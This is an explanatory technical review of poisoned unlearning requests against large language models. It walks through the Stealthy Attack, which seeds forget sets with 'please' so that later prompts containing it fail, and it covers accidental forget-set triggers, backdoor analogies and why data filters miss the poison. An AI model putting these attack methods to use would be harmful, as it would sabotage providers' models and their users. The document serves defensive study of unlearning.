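# Defending LLM unlearning against poisoned requests: limits on scope, and why general data-poisoning defences fall short

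## What is an unlearning request, and how can it be poisoned?

Machine unlearning removes particular data, and what a model learned from them, after the model has finished training. In an unlearning request, a person or firm asks the model's provider to do this. One reason to ask is that large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text from huge collections of writing, can memorise personal details such as social security numbers and repeat them to strangers, or reproduce passages of a copyrighted novel. They can also contain knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites two privacy laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, as requiring services to delete information in training data when a user asks. Providers also face copyright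 claims, such as *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

The exact way to honour a request is to delete the data and train the model again from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues call this the best approach in principle and often intractable in practice, because of the computation it takes. The usual substitute is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the finished model. Let $\mathcal{A}$ stand for the training procedure, $D$ for all the training data, and $D_f$ for the *forget set*, the examples whose influence the update should remove. The aim is then

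$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f),$$

that is, parameters that make the model behave as if the forget set had never been there.

The approximation is loose. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed the gradient-based methods published up to mid-2026 and found none that produces a model matching one retrained without the forget set. Gradient ascent, the oldest of these methods, leaves most of the underlying representations intact and mainly changes whether the model outputs the knowledge under ordinary prompts.

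### The objective, and three ways to fill it in

Fine-tuning methods for unlearning share a formula with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[L_f(y,x,\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[L_r(y,x,\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its answer. The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model becomes less likely to give the answers in the forget set. The retain loss $L_r$ falls as the model does better on the *retain set* $D_r$, examples meant to preserve its other abilities. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss.

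Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) work with three unlearning methods in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, the study of poisoned requests most relevant to defence. All three use the ordinary training loss, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, as their retain loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. They differ in the forget loss.

Gradient difference (GD) reverses the sign of the training loss on the forget set:

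$$L_f^{\text{GD}} = \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Minimising this lowers the probability of the original answer. Without the retain term, the method is plain gradient ascent. Its well-known defect is that the logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss keeps falling long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and each further step changes the parameters as much as the last. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone, the model's performance on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and its output became gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

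Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is their repair. It adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half:

$$L_f^{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The NPO loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This weight starts at 1, when the two models still agree, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, so examples the model has already unlearned have less effect on training. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has become ten times less likely has a weight of about 0.18. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes equivalent to gradient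 ascent.

The third method, IDK, does not push any answer away. It replaces each answer in the forget set with a refusal, $y_{\text{idk}}$, such as "I do not know the answer", and trains on that in the normal direction:

$$L_f^{\text{IDK}} = -\log p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)$$

In every case the requester's text goes into the forget term. For somebody who wants to misuse the process, that is the way in.

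### Who supplies what

Ren and colleagues assume that the requester supplies the corpus to forget but has no control over the unlearning algorithm. The provider runs the algorithm, and may filter the submitted data beforehand or fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards.

One reason a provider might train on text supplied by a requester is that it may not be able to find the relevant text itself. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, observe that a model's memory of one fact can stem from many training documents, and they compare finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack. A requester who supplies a copy saves the provider that search. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, describe the drawbacks. Sensitive text can leak on its way to the provider. The provider also has to check that the requester is entitled to the removal and that the submitted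 data stay within its scope, and both are hard to audit. For instance, a requester could slip in records that belong to other users. They propose that the requester give only a name or a short description, and that the provider extract the material to forget from the model.

The threat models include such request services, but it is unclear how many exist. Ren and colleagues write that providers "can offer" them but name no provider that does. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes growing pressure on providers to remove people, brands and other entities from their models, but its threat model also assumes a deployed model with an unlearning service. Neither paper establishes that a commercial provider today accepts a stranger's forget set and trains on it. Ren and colleagues took their measurements from benchmark runs on two open models,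 LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral v0.3 (7 billion), not from an incident at a working service.

### What makes a request poisoned

A *poisoned request* is an unlearning request whose forget set someone altered or chose in order to cause harm beyond the requested removal. The requester can rewrite the text, or pick genuine records whose removal will do damage elsewhere.

In ordinary data poisoning, an attacker plants text in the corpus before or during the original training, and the model carries the fault from then on. With a poisoned unlearning request, the model is sound until the provider honours the request. The requester may also have more leverage, because they may write the entire forget set, whereas someone who poisons a web-scale corpus contributes only a small fraction of it. Some attacks combine the two methods. In their review of earlier work, Li, Zhu and colleagues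 describe one in which the attacker poisons the training data so that a later unlearning request activates a dormant fault.

Unlearning can also be used to remove poison. A provider who discovers that a model reacts to a planted trigger may try to make the model unlearn the reaction. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites work of this kind on image classifiers, models that link images with text, and fine-tuned language models. Success in that work is little evidence about poisoned requests, because there the unlearning update is used to remove a harmful association already in the model.

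Recovery attacks try to get lost knowledge back from a model after unlearning, using jailbreak prompts, direct changes to the model's internal activations, or a little further fine-tuning. If a recovery attack works, the removal has failed, whereas a poisoned request can leave the removal intact and break something else. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) covers a related attack, which tries to find out which prompts a model was made to forget.

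A poisoned request is hardest to distinguish from one that is merely bad. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that forget sets often fail to match what the model has memorised, and that this mismatch destabilises unlearning and lowers overall performance even when nobody intends harm. An example the model barely knows can still produce a large gradient, so the update disturbs other abilities while removing almost nothing. Whether a request is poisoned depends on the requester's intent, which a provider cannot observe. The provider can observe the damage, but an honest requester may cause some of the same kind.

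Poisoned requests differ in what their makers want:

- Some aim at a general loss of utility, as in the Stealthy Attack of Ren and colleagues, which makes common words more frequent in the forget set so that the model later answers badly when ordinary users type them.
- Some aim at a hidden trigger, a phrase that switches on behaviour which nobody sees without it.
- Some would aim at the model's safety behaviour, so that after the update it complies with dangerous prompts it used to refuse.
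- Some aim at an entity that the request never names, as when Li, Zhu and colleagues submit removable "proxy" entities whose internal representations overlap with those of the real target.

Not all the known examples fit this scheme. Shang and colleagues poison a forget set to plant a trigger that restores the forgotten knowledge, but their attacker runs the unlearning and has full access to the model and the training pipeline. That attacker is a dishonest provider or someone who releases a tampered-with open model, not a requester. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies requests that change both the written reasoning and the final answer of a reasoning model, a more targeted aim than general loss of utility. Its claim that no earlier work had studied malicious unlearning against language models is mistaken, because Ren and colleagues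 had published such an attack the year before.

### TOFU, RWKU and the ROUGE-L score

Two benchmarks supply most of the test material. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Since the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset, so the experimenter controls exactly what it is taught. The experimenter fine-tunes the model on all 200 authors, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data). Four sets of questions then test the model on the forgotten authors, the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. The last three sets are increasingly distant from the forgotten material, so they give some idea of how far the damage from unlearning spreads.

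RWKU, the benchmark of Jin and colleagues, tests whether a model can unlearn real knowledge about 200 famous people, chosen by the traffic to their Wikipedia pages. It checks whether the model still knows them with 13,131 probes: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions, and 6,984 adversarial prompts designed to elicit the knowledge. Another 11,379 probes check neighbouring facts that the model should keep. RWKU provides only a target and a model, with no forget set or retain set, partly because supplying sensitive text for removal can itself leak it. Ren and colleagues depart from this design because an attack through the forget set requires one. They unlearn a corpus about one celebrity, use a second celebrity's corpus as the retain set, and measure utility on a third.

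The main measure in their experiments is ROUGE-L recall, which compares a model's answer with a reference answer. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the number of words in the reference. One TOFU question asks which genre an invented author mainly writes in. The ten-word reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction."

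| Model's answer | Reference words matched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer, word for word | 10 | 1.0 |
| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance. | 8 | 0.8 |
| Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction. | 5 | 0.5 |
| I do not know the answer. | 1 ("the") | 0.1 |

The wrong answer in the second row scores higher than the correct paraphrase in the third. Maini and colleagues use the score as a stand-in for accuracy, which works because a model fine-tuned on TOFU tends to repeat the wording it learned. Small differences in score deserve little weight, but a fall from 0.7 to 0.2 is large enough to matter.

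A low score on forgotten material means the model no longer gives the answer, but not that it resembles a model that never saw the material. Before any fine-tuning on the invented authors, the Llama-2-7B model of Maini and colleagues scored 0.364 on questions about them, simply by producing plausible sentences with some of the right words. After GD on an honest request to forget 5 per cent of TOFU, the newer LLaMA model of Ren and colleagues scored 0.005, which is lower than a model that had never seen the material would score. To test for equivalence, Maini and colleagues compare the probabilities the unlearned model assigns to true and false answers with those from a model that never trained on the forget set. None of their four baseline methods passed that test while leaving a usable model.

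Honest requests also lower the model's scores on questions it should still answer. In the same LLaMA experiment, the average score on three sets of such questions was 0.940 before unlearning and fell to 0.706 after GD, 0.747 after NPO and 0.664 after IDK. GD halved the score on the invented authors the model was supposed to remember, from 0.992 to 0.496. Measuring the effect of poison in a request therefore requires comparing the outcome with that of an honest request of the same size, not with the model before unlearning.

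## Why does a poisoned request damage answers to unrelated questions?

Honest requests on TOFU do most of their damage close to the forgotten material. The Stealthy Attack (SA) instead damages answers to ordinary questions that contain the word "please". Without that word, the model answers them about as well as it would after an honest request. Ren and colleagues trace this to two weaknesses of unlearning by fine-tuning. The forget loss acts on every word of the requester's text, including the ordinary ones, and the objective has no term for an ordinary question that contains an unlearning signal.

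### The forget loss acts on every word

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. On a running passage of $T$ tokens, gradient ascent therefore minimises

$$L_f = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the prefix, everything that comes before token $x_t$. Ren and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an imaginary book, *Watermelon on the Moon*, and a forget set that contains the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". If each word counts as one token, the sum has eleven terms, and minimising it pushes down eleven probabilities. Five of them are:

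| Word that becomes less likely | Prefix |
|---|---|
| author | The |
| Watermelon | The author of |
| Moon | The author of Watermelon on the |
| born | The author of Watermelon on the Moon was |
| 1988 | The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in |

Only the last row holds the birth year. Ideally the update would make the model act ignorant when a prompt names the book, and would leave "the author" alone. The "Watermelon" row rules that out, because the only cue for withholding "Watermelon" is three ordinary words, "The author of". In the "born" row, the prefix includes the title, but it also includes "author", which makes "born" likely whatever the book. Nothing in the loss ties the suppression of "born" to the title alone. The model has also already merged the whole prefix into one set of internal vectors that represent the text, so the update cannot act on the title's share separately.

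Ordinary words therefore become less likely as output, and in the prefix they become cues for the model to act ignorant. The second effect matters more for poisoned requests. TOFU consists of questions and answers, and the loss covers only the answer, given the question. GD therefore never lowers the probability of a "please" in the question, but that "please" is in the prefix of every word in the answer. IDK is vulnerable for the same reason. It suppresses nothing, but it makes a refusal more likely after the whole question, including the "please".

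The retain loss counteracts this effect, but Ren and colleagues point out that it cannot cancel it precisely, since the retain set may not contain the same ordinary words as the forget set. This mismatch may be the more important part of the explanation. Every English forget set is full of words such as "the" and "what", yet honest requests do not make models useless on questions that contain them, presumably because the retain set is full of them too. The retain loss does not protect a word in this way if it is common in the forget set but rare in the retain set.

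Two other studies reach a similar diagnosis for unlearning without malicious requests. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) divides each answer in the forget set into unwanted words, which carry the private or copyrighted information, and general words. It hypothesises that unlearning the whole answer also removes general information shared with the retain set. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much each token influences a model before and after unlearning, and attributes catastrophic forgetting to penalising all tokens indiscriminately. It also finds that unlearning seems to work by disrupting the model's focus on the keywords that support the correct answer. Emphasising those keywords in the prompt often restored the answer.

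### No term covers an ordinary question beside a signal

Suppose a model has unlearned *Watermelon on the Moon*, and a user asks in one prompt who wrote the book and where the Eiffel Tower is. The model answers neither question, although it still knows where the tower is. Ren and colleagues base this claim on earlier experiments with mixed prompts, in which the unlearning signal dominated the model's representation of the whole prompt.

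Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to the training objective. The forget loss trains the model to act ignorant on prompts that contain an unlearning signal and ask about the target. The retain loss trains it to answer normally on prompts that contain no signal. Neither term covers prompts that contain a signal but ask about something else. The model can therefore fit the training data equally well by acting ignorant only when the question concerns the target or by acting ignorant whenever the signal is present, and nothing in the objective favours the narrower rule. Their proposed defence, Scope-aware Unlearning (SU), adds a term for the missing case.

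SA depends on both weaknesses. If ordinary words could not become signals, a requester could spoil answers only to prompts that mention the forgotten material, which few users would type. If a signal affected only questions about the target, turning "please" into a signal would do little harm.

### The Stealthy Attack and its results

The attack rewrites part of the forget set to use a chosen common word more often, while keeping the sentences natural. Ren and colleagues used "please" in TOFU's questions and "then" in RWKU's passages. The added words made up 2.13 per cent of tokens in TOFU and 1.12 per cent in RWKU.

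Those percentages understate how widely "please" spreads, because it went into about a third of the entries. When the model has to forget 10 per cent of TOFU, "please" appears in roughly 130 of the 400 entries, while an author's name can appear in at most 20 or so. This makes "please" a more consistent cue than any name the model is supposed to forget.

Ren and colleagues applied GD, NPO and IDK to both LLaMA and Mistral, and averaged every result over five random seeds. Clean utility is the mean ROUGE-L score on the three sets of TOFU questions that the model should still answer, and trigger utility is the score on the same sets with the benign trigger added. The scores below are for forgetting 10 per cent of TOFU, and the two rows of averages are simple means of the rows above them.

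| Model and method | Clean utility, honest request | Clean utility, poisoned request | Trigger utility, honest request | Trigger utility, poisoned request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GD | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 |
| LLaMA, IDK | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 |
| LLaMA, average | 0.662 | 0.697 | 0.637 | 0.180 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 |
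| Mistral, NPO | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 |
| Mistral, IDK | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 |
| Mistral, average | 0.499 | 0.492 | 0.466 | 0.087 |

Without any defence, the attack cut average trigger utility from 0.637 to 0.180 on LLaMA and from 0.466 to 0.087 on Mistral. Average clean utility rose slightly on LLaMA and barely changed on Mistral. The word "please" is harmless in itself. After an honest request under GD, adding it to the questions lowered LLaMA's utility by only 0.019. Forgetting also worked as usual, with the poisoned and honest runs differing by less than 0.05 on questions about the forgotten authors in all six cases. A provider who tested the updated model on the forgotten material and on ordinary questions would find nothing wrong.

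The damage also reaches subjects that honest requests mostly spare. On questions with "please", LLaMA after an honest GD request scored 0.480 on the remaining invented authors, 0.853 on real authors and 0.715 on world facts. After the poisoned request, the three scores were 0.187, 0.156 and 0.136. Scores fell by about four fifths on real authors and world facts, the subjects furthest from the forget set, and by about three fifths on the invented authors, the nearest subject. The damage depends on whether the prompt contains "please" and hardly at all on the prompt's subject.

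Smaller requests did less harm. When the request covered 5 per cent of TOFU, average trigger utility fell from 0.684 to 0.381 on LLaMA and from 0.494 to 0.206 on Mistral. In the mildest case, NPO on LLaMA, trigger utility fell only from 0.741 to 0.552. Ren and colleagues suggest that the number of training steps explains the difference, since a larger forget set means more steps in their setup.

Under GD on LLaMA, results also varied a good deal between seeds. With 10 per cent forgotten, the standard deviation of trigger utility was 0.188 around a mean of 0.160. Because scores cannot be negative, at least one of the five runs must have scored above 0.33, about twice the mean. With 5 per cent forgotten, the standard deviation was 0.270 around a mean of 0.236. Other combinations were much steadier, such as NPO on Mistral (0.018 around 0.012) and IDK on LLaMA (0.030 around 0.164), both with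 10 per cent forgotten. An attacker gets only one attempt per request, which may largely fail under GD on LLaMA.

ROUGE-L compares only the words of the reply. Ren and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. On LLaMA, with 10 per cent forgotten, this fell on trigger questions from 0.521 to 0.291 under GD and from 0.580 to 0.215 under NPO. Under IDK it barely changed, from 0.594 to 0.561, and the result on Mistral was similar. They describe the probability scores as highly consistent with ROUGE-L, but under IDK the two measures differ. This is probably because IDK mainly changes how a reply begins. The model opens with a refusal, but the words of the right answer remain likely once it starts to answer. If so, the model keeps the knowledge after a poisoned IDK request, and the trigger only blocks access to it.

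Updating fewer parameters does not prevent the damage. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original parameters and training a small set of added ones. With LoRA on 10 per cent of TOFU, the attack cut trigger utility from 0.737 to 0.093 under GD, from 0.723 to 0.345 under NPO and from 0.655 to 0.379 under IDK. Under GD, the poisoned model scored 0.354 on questions about the authors it was meant to forget, far higher than its 0.093 on ordinary questions containing "please".

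RWKU's forget set is running text, so Ren and colleagues could apply only GD and NPO. They averaged their results over five sets of celebrities.

| Model and method | Trigger utility, honest request | Trigger utility, poisoned request | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GD | 0.607 | 0.415 | 31% |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.450 | 0.382 | 15% |
| Mistral, GD | 0.589 | 0.289 | 51% |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.536 | 0.392 | 27% |

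These drops are much smaller than those on TOFU. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to GD's more aggressive updates. The benchmarks may differ because the RWKU forget sets contained about half the share of added words, used a different word, and covered one real person instead of 20 invented ones. No experiment separates these possible causes. For a provider, the RWKU figures are probably the better guide to the damage a request about a real person could do, while the TOFU figures show how severe the damage can get.

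### How far the results support the explanation

If the forget loss doesn't distinguish target words from ordinary words, the model should start to treat both as signals at the same time. Ren and colleagues tracked both effects during training on TOFU and found that they began between steps 10 and 20. This fits their account, but it is weak evidence, because under almost any explanation both effects would begin once the update is strong enough to change the model's answers.

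More specific predictions remain untested. The damage should grow with the number of added words, but each benchmark used only one insertion rate. Adding "please" to the forget set should leave other polite words harmless, but there was no control for this. If the harm comes from the mismatch between the forget and retain sets, a retain set in which "please" is equally common should protect the model even without a new loss term. Testing this would take little compute and would show whether frequency in the forget set does the harm by itself or only relative to the retain set.

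SU provides a more direct test of the second weakness. If the missing term is to blame, adding it should restore trigger utility, and SU does restore much of it. But the training prompts SU adds also counteract the first weakness, because they place forget-set text, some of it containing "please", in front of ordinary questions. SU's success therefore does not show how much each weakness contributes to the damage.

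The group that devised the attack made all these measurements, using two fairly small models and two trigger words. No other group appears to have published a replication.

### Forgetting as an accidental backdoor

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that words from a forget set can spoil unrelated answers, even without an attacker. The paper explains this by analogy with a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model on examples that pair a trigger with a wrong output, so that the trigger later produces that output in any context. On this account, an ordinary unlearning update does the same by accident, even though nobody has altered the text of the forget set. The forget set acts as the poisoned data, its words are the triggers, and the wrong output is a disrupted internal representation.

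The analogy is closest for representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that works on internal representations instead of answers. Its loss is

$$\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z^f_\theta - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z^r_\theta - z^r_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

Here $z^f_\theta$ and $z^r_\theta$ are the model's representations of forget-set and retain-set text at a chosen layer, $z^r_{\text{ref}}$ is the representation of the same retain-set text before unlearning, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ are weights. The first term trains the model to produce a meaningless representation whenever its input contains forget-set words. Like the GD, NPO and IDK objectives, this one has no term that covers those words inside an ordinary question.

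NPO and its relatives have no random direction in their loss, so Dang and colleagues need another argument to cover them. They show that adding small random noise to a representation raises the expected loss on the forget set, by an amount proportional to the noise variance and the curvature of the loss, provided the loss is locally convex. From this they conclude that methods which raise the loss directly also act like added noise. That conclusion does not follow from the mathematics, since a loss can rise for reasons other than noise. They support it instead with a measurement showing that a middle layer reacted much less to added noise in models unlearned by either kind of method than in the original model.

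Their main experiment used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and forget sets of biology papers and computer-security text that could help someone cause harm. To test the damage, they replaced one wrong option in each question of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The correct option stayed in place, so a model that knew the answer could still pick it.

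| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy with the inserted term |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before unlearning | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| After RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| After NPO (one variant) | 55.8% | 29.4% |
| After NPO (another variant) | 56.2% | 43.2% |

The original model did slightly better with the inserted term, probably because an absurd option is easy to rule out, but every unlearned model did worse. Nine unlearning methods were tested with the term present. Those that work on representations averaged 23 per cent below the original model's accuracy, and NPO and its relatives averaged 43 per cent below. The first NPO variant scored close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so it had almost no usable knowledge left when the term appeared. The effect was at least as strong on other models. Llama-3-8B fell from 60.3 to 34.4 per cent after RMU, and Mistral-7B from 58.2 to 27.2.

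Dang and colleagues did test other predictions of the backdoor account. They treat the inserted term as random noise in the representation, which spreads to the output in proportion to its size. Pushing harder during unlearning should therefore make the model more fragile, and accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as they raised $c$ in RMU or the corresponding setting in a variant. The model should also be most sensitive to words typical of the forget set. When they ranked two-word phrases by similarity to their source documents, the most similar phrases did the most damage. With RMU, longer phrases reduced accuracy more, from 52.7 per cent with two-word phrases to 41.8 per cent with sixteen-word phrases. Finally, if a backdoor is the cause, making the model less sensitive to the trigger should help, and their own defence, random noise augmentation, usually does.

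The poisoned request did almost no damage in a run where unlearning itself failed. On a benchmark of news articles, Dang and colleagues could not find settings that removed the target knowledge and left the model usable. Their mildest RMU run removed practically nothing, and the model scored 51.0 on questions with forget-set examples placed in front of them, against 51.8 for the original model. They expected this, because an update too weak to cause forgetting should also be too weak to create a trigger. This fragility may therefore be hard to avoid in methods that do suppress knowledge, unless something else in the objective limits where the suppression applies.

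The two accounts are compatible, and together they explain why an attacker has to alter the forget set. A word like "please" has little to do with the content of any document, so after an honest request it should be among the weakest triggers, as the loss of 0.019 on LLaMA suggests. SA makes up for this by making the word frequent in the forget set. Dang and colleagues did not vary frequency or test malicious requests. Their results confirm that unlearning turns words from the forget set into triggers, but only Ren and colleagues provide evidence that a requester can choose the word.

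## Why does screening the submitted data miss the poison?

A provider can inspect a forget set before training on it, but most existing filters for poisoned training data flag individual examples that stand out from the rest. The Stealthy Attack (SA) contains little for them to flag, because each question containing "please" is ordinary and only the number of such questions is unusual.

### What the common filters assume

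High-loss removal is the simplest filter. The provider runs the current model over each submitted passage, computes the average loss per token,

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

and discards the passages with the highest scores. In ordinary data poisoning this makes sense. A model that has learned from mostly clean data predicts clean examples well and does badly on examples that contradict them, such as a photograph of a dog with the label "cat". The filter therefore assumes that poison contradicts what the model has learned.

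SA does not introduce contradictions into the data. On TOFU, it changes the wording of a question but keeps the true answer. Ren and colleagues found that, before any unlearning, adding "please" to the test questions lowered LLaMA's average score only from 0.940 to 0.926, so the loss on the answers probably changed little too.

Perplexity is the exponential of the same average loss. If the provider computes it with the model it is about to update, a perplexity filter ranks the passages exactly as high-loss removal does. With a separate model, the score measures how natural the text is, whether or not the updated model knows its content. This approach relies on poisoned text reading oddly, which is true of some attacks. One version of the attack in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* appends the same 20-token string to every example, and the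 search for that string does not reward fluency. A perplexity filter would probably flag the resulting text, though the paper does not test any filter. SA's sentences are short and natural, so a perplexity filter is much less likely to flag them.

Outlier tests turn each example into a vector and measure its distance from the centre of some collection. They work only if poison shifts the data visibly, and their results depend on which collection is used. If the provider compares a forget set with ordinary text, even an honest request is an outlier, since it consists of one person's private details or one novel's invented names. Adding "please" to a question would, if anything, make it more typical. If the provider compares entries only with each other, the requester has written all the data that the test treats as normal.

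Clustering and spectral tests use the model's internal representations. A clustering test splits the examples into groups and treats a small, compact group as suspect. A spectral test finds the direction in which the representations vary most and discards the examples furthest along it. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation differs from the average clean one by a vector $\Delta$. The covariance of the whole set is then

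$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The direction of greatest variation lines up with $\Delta$ only if the last term outweighs the ordinary variation in the first two. With image classifiers, the defender usually compares images that share a label, which keeps the ordinary variation small. A TOFU forget set covers up to 20 authors, with questions on topics ranging from birthplaces to book titles. One polite word probably adds little to that variation. If so, the test would separate entries by author or kind of question and discard honest ones.

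Even with the right direction, the spectral test needs a clean majority. Along $\Delta$, poisoned examples are $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the overall mean, and clean ones are $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from it. When a third of the set is poisoned, the poisoned examples are twice as far from the mean as the clean ones. At one half the distances are equal, and beyond that the filter discards the clean examples. A requester who writes the entire forget set can poison any share of it. SA rewrites only about a third of the entries, which leaves a clean majority. If a filter fails against SA, the more likely reason is that the rewriting causes no visible shift.

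A provider could also test the forget set as a whole, for example by comparing its word frequencies with those of the retain set. On TOFU, a word that appears in a third of the entries and hardly anywhere else should be easy to notice. But some words are also unusually common in honest forget sets. A batch of one company's letters may say "please" in every paragraph, and a songwriter's lyrics repeat refrains. Nobody appears to have published a test of frequency screening against poisoned requests, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

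### High-loss removal against the Stealthy Attack

Ren and colleagues tested one filter, high-loss removal, on poisoned requests to forget 10 per cent of TOFU. They discarded a proportion $p$ of the entries, starting with those with the highest loss. They also use $p$ for the share of entries that the attack rewrites, which was 0.33, so a perfect filter would have removed nearly all the poison.

Filtering recovered about a third of the lost trigger utility on LLaMA and a quarter on Mistral. Averaged over GD, NPO and IDK, trigger utility was 0.180 on LLaMA and 0.087 on Mistral with no defence, 0.336 and 0.181 after filtering, and 0.637 and 0.466 after an honest request.

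Even this gain may come mostly from shrinking the request rather than from finding poison. Discarding a third of the entries turns a request to forget 10 per cent of TOFU into one to forget about 6.7 per cent, and smaller poisoned requests do less damage even without a filter. The right-hand column below gives an estimate of trigger utility for an unfiltered poisoned request of that size, interpolated linearly between the undefended results at 5 and 10 per cent.

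| Model and method | Measured, after high-loss removal | Estimated, no filter but a smaller request |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GD | 0.308 | 0.211 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.418 | 0.440 |
| LLaMA, IDK | 0.282 | 0.291 |
| LLaMA, average | 0.336 | 0.314 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.224 | 0.141 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.118 | 0.166 |
| Mistral, IDK | 0.200 | 0.193 |
| Mistral, average | 0.181 | 0.166 |

On average, the filter and the estimate are nearly equal. The filter clearly beats the estimate only under GD, where results varied widely between seeds, and it falls short under NPO. This suggests that discarding a third of the entries at random might have worked almost as well, although the estimate is crude because it comes from a straight line through two points. Ren and colleagues do not report random removal as a control, which would have been easy to run.

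The filter also weakened forgetting in some cases. Under NPO, the score on questions about the forgotten authors (lower means better forgetting) rose from 0.225 to 0.312 on LLaMA and from 0.068 to 0.136 on Mistral. Under GD, it stayed below 0.01 on both models.

Ren and colleagues conclude that existing defences against data poisoning are ineffective in unlearning, but they tested only one simple filtering method. They did not try perplexity under a separate model, distance between embeddings, clustering or a spectral test, and one of these might do better. On the other hand, SA is not an adaptive attack, since it has no step for evading a filter. A requester who knew which filter the provider used could presumably do more damage.

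No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a stronger filter on poisoned forget sets for language models. *FIT to Forget* (2026) filters incoming requests to a language model, but for redundancy rather than poison. When successive requests overlap, their gradients add up along shared directions and push the probabilities of shared words towards zero, which can wreck the model. The method compares each chunk of a new request with earlier requests by embedding similarity. If a chunk looks redundant, the method compares the loss on the new request with and without that chunk, and keeps the chunk if the comparison shows that it still matters.

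This filter would probably miss SA, although SA resembles the fault it guards against. In both cases, suppression from many entries accumulates on a shared word. But the poisoned entries in SA concern different facts, so their embeddings should differ, and the repetition occurs within one request, not between requests.

### Was the submitted image in the training set?

A provider can also check whether the submitted data belong to the training set. The definition of unlearning assumes that they do, because it removes $D_f$ from $D$. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a requester breaks this assumption. Its figures come from image classifiers, so they do not carry over to language models, but it is the most detailed published study of such checks against a deliberate attack.

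Their attacker starts with genuine training images and makes small pixel changes chosen to raise the model's errors after unlearning. The altered images look almost identical to the originals. After gradient ascent on forget sets of 10 to 100 such images, test accuracy fell as low as 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among the ten classes would score 10 per cent, and as low as 0.4 per cent on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. An honest request to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images left accuracy at about 88 per cent. An attacker who could query the model's loss but had no access to its parameters still brought accuracy down to 8.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 per cent on ImageNet.

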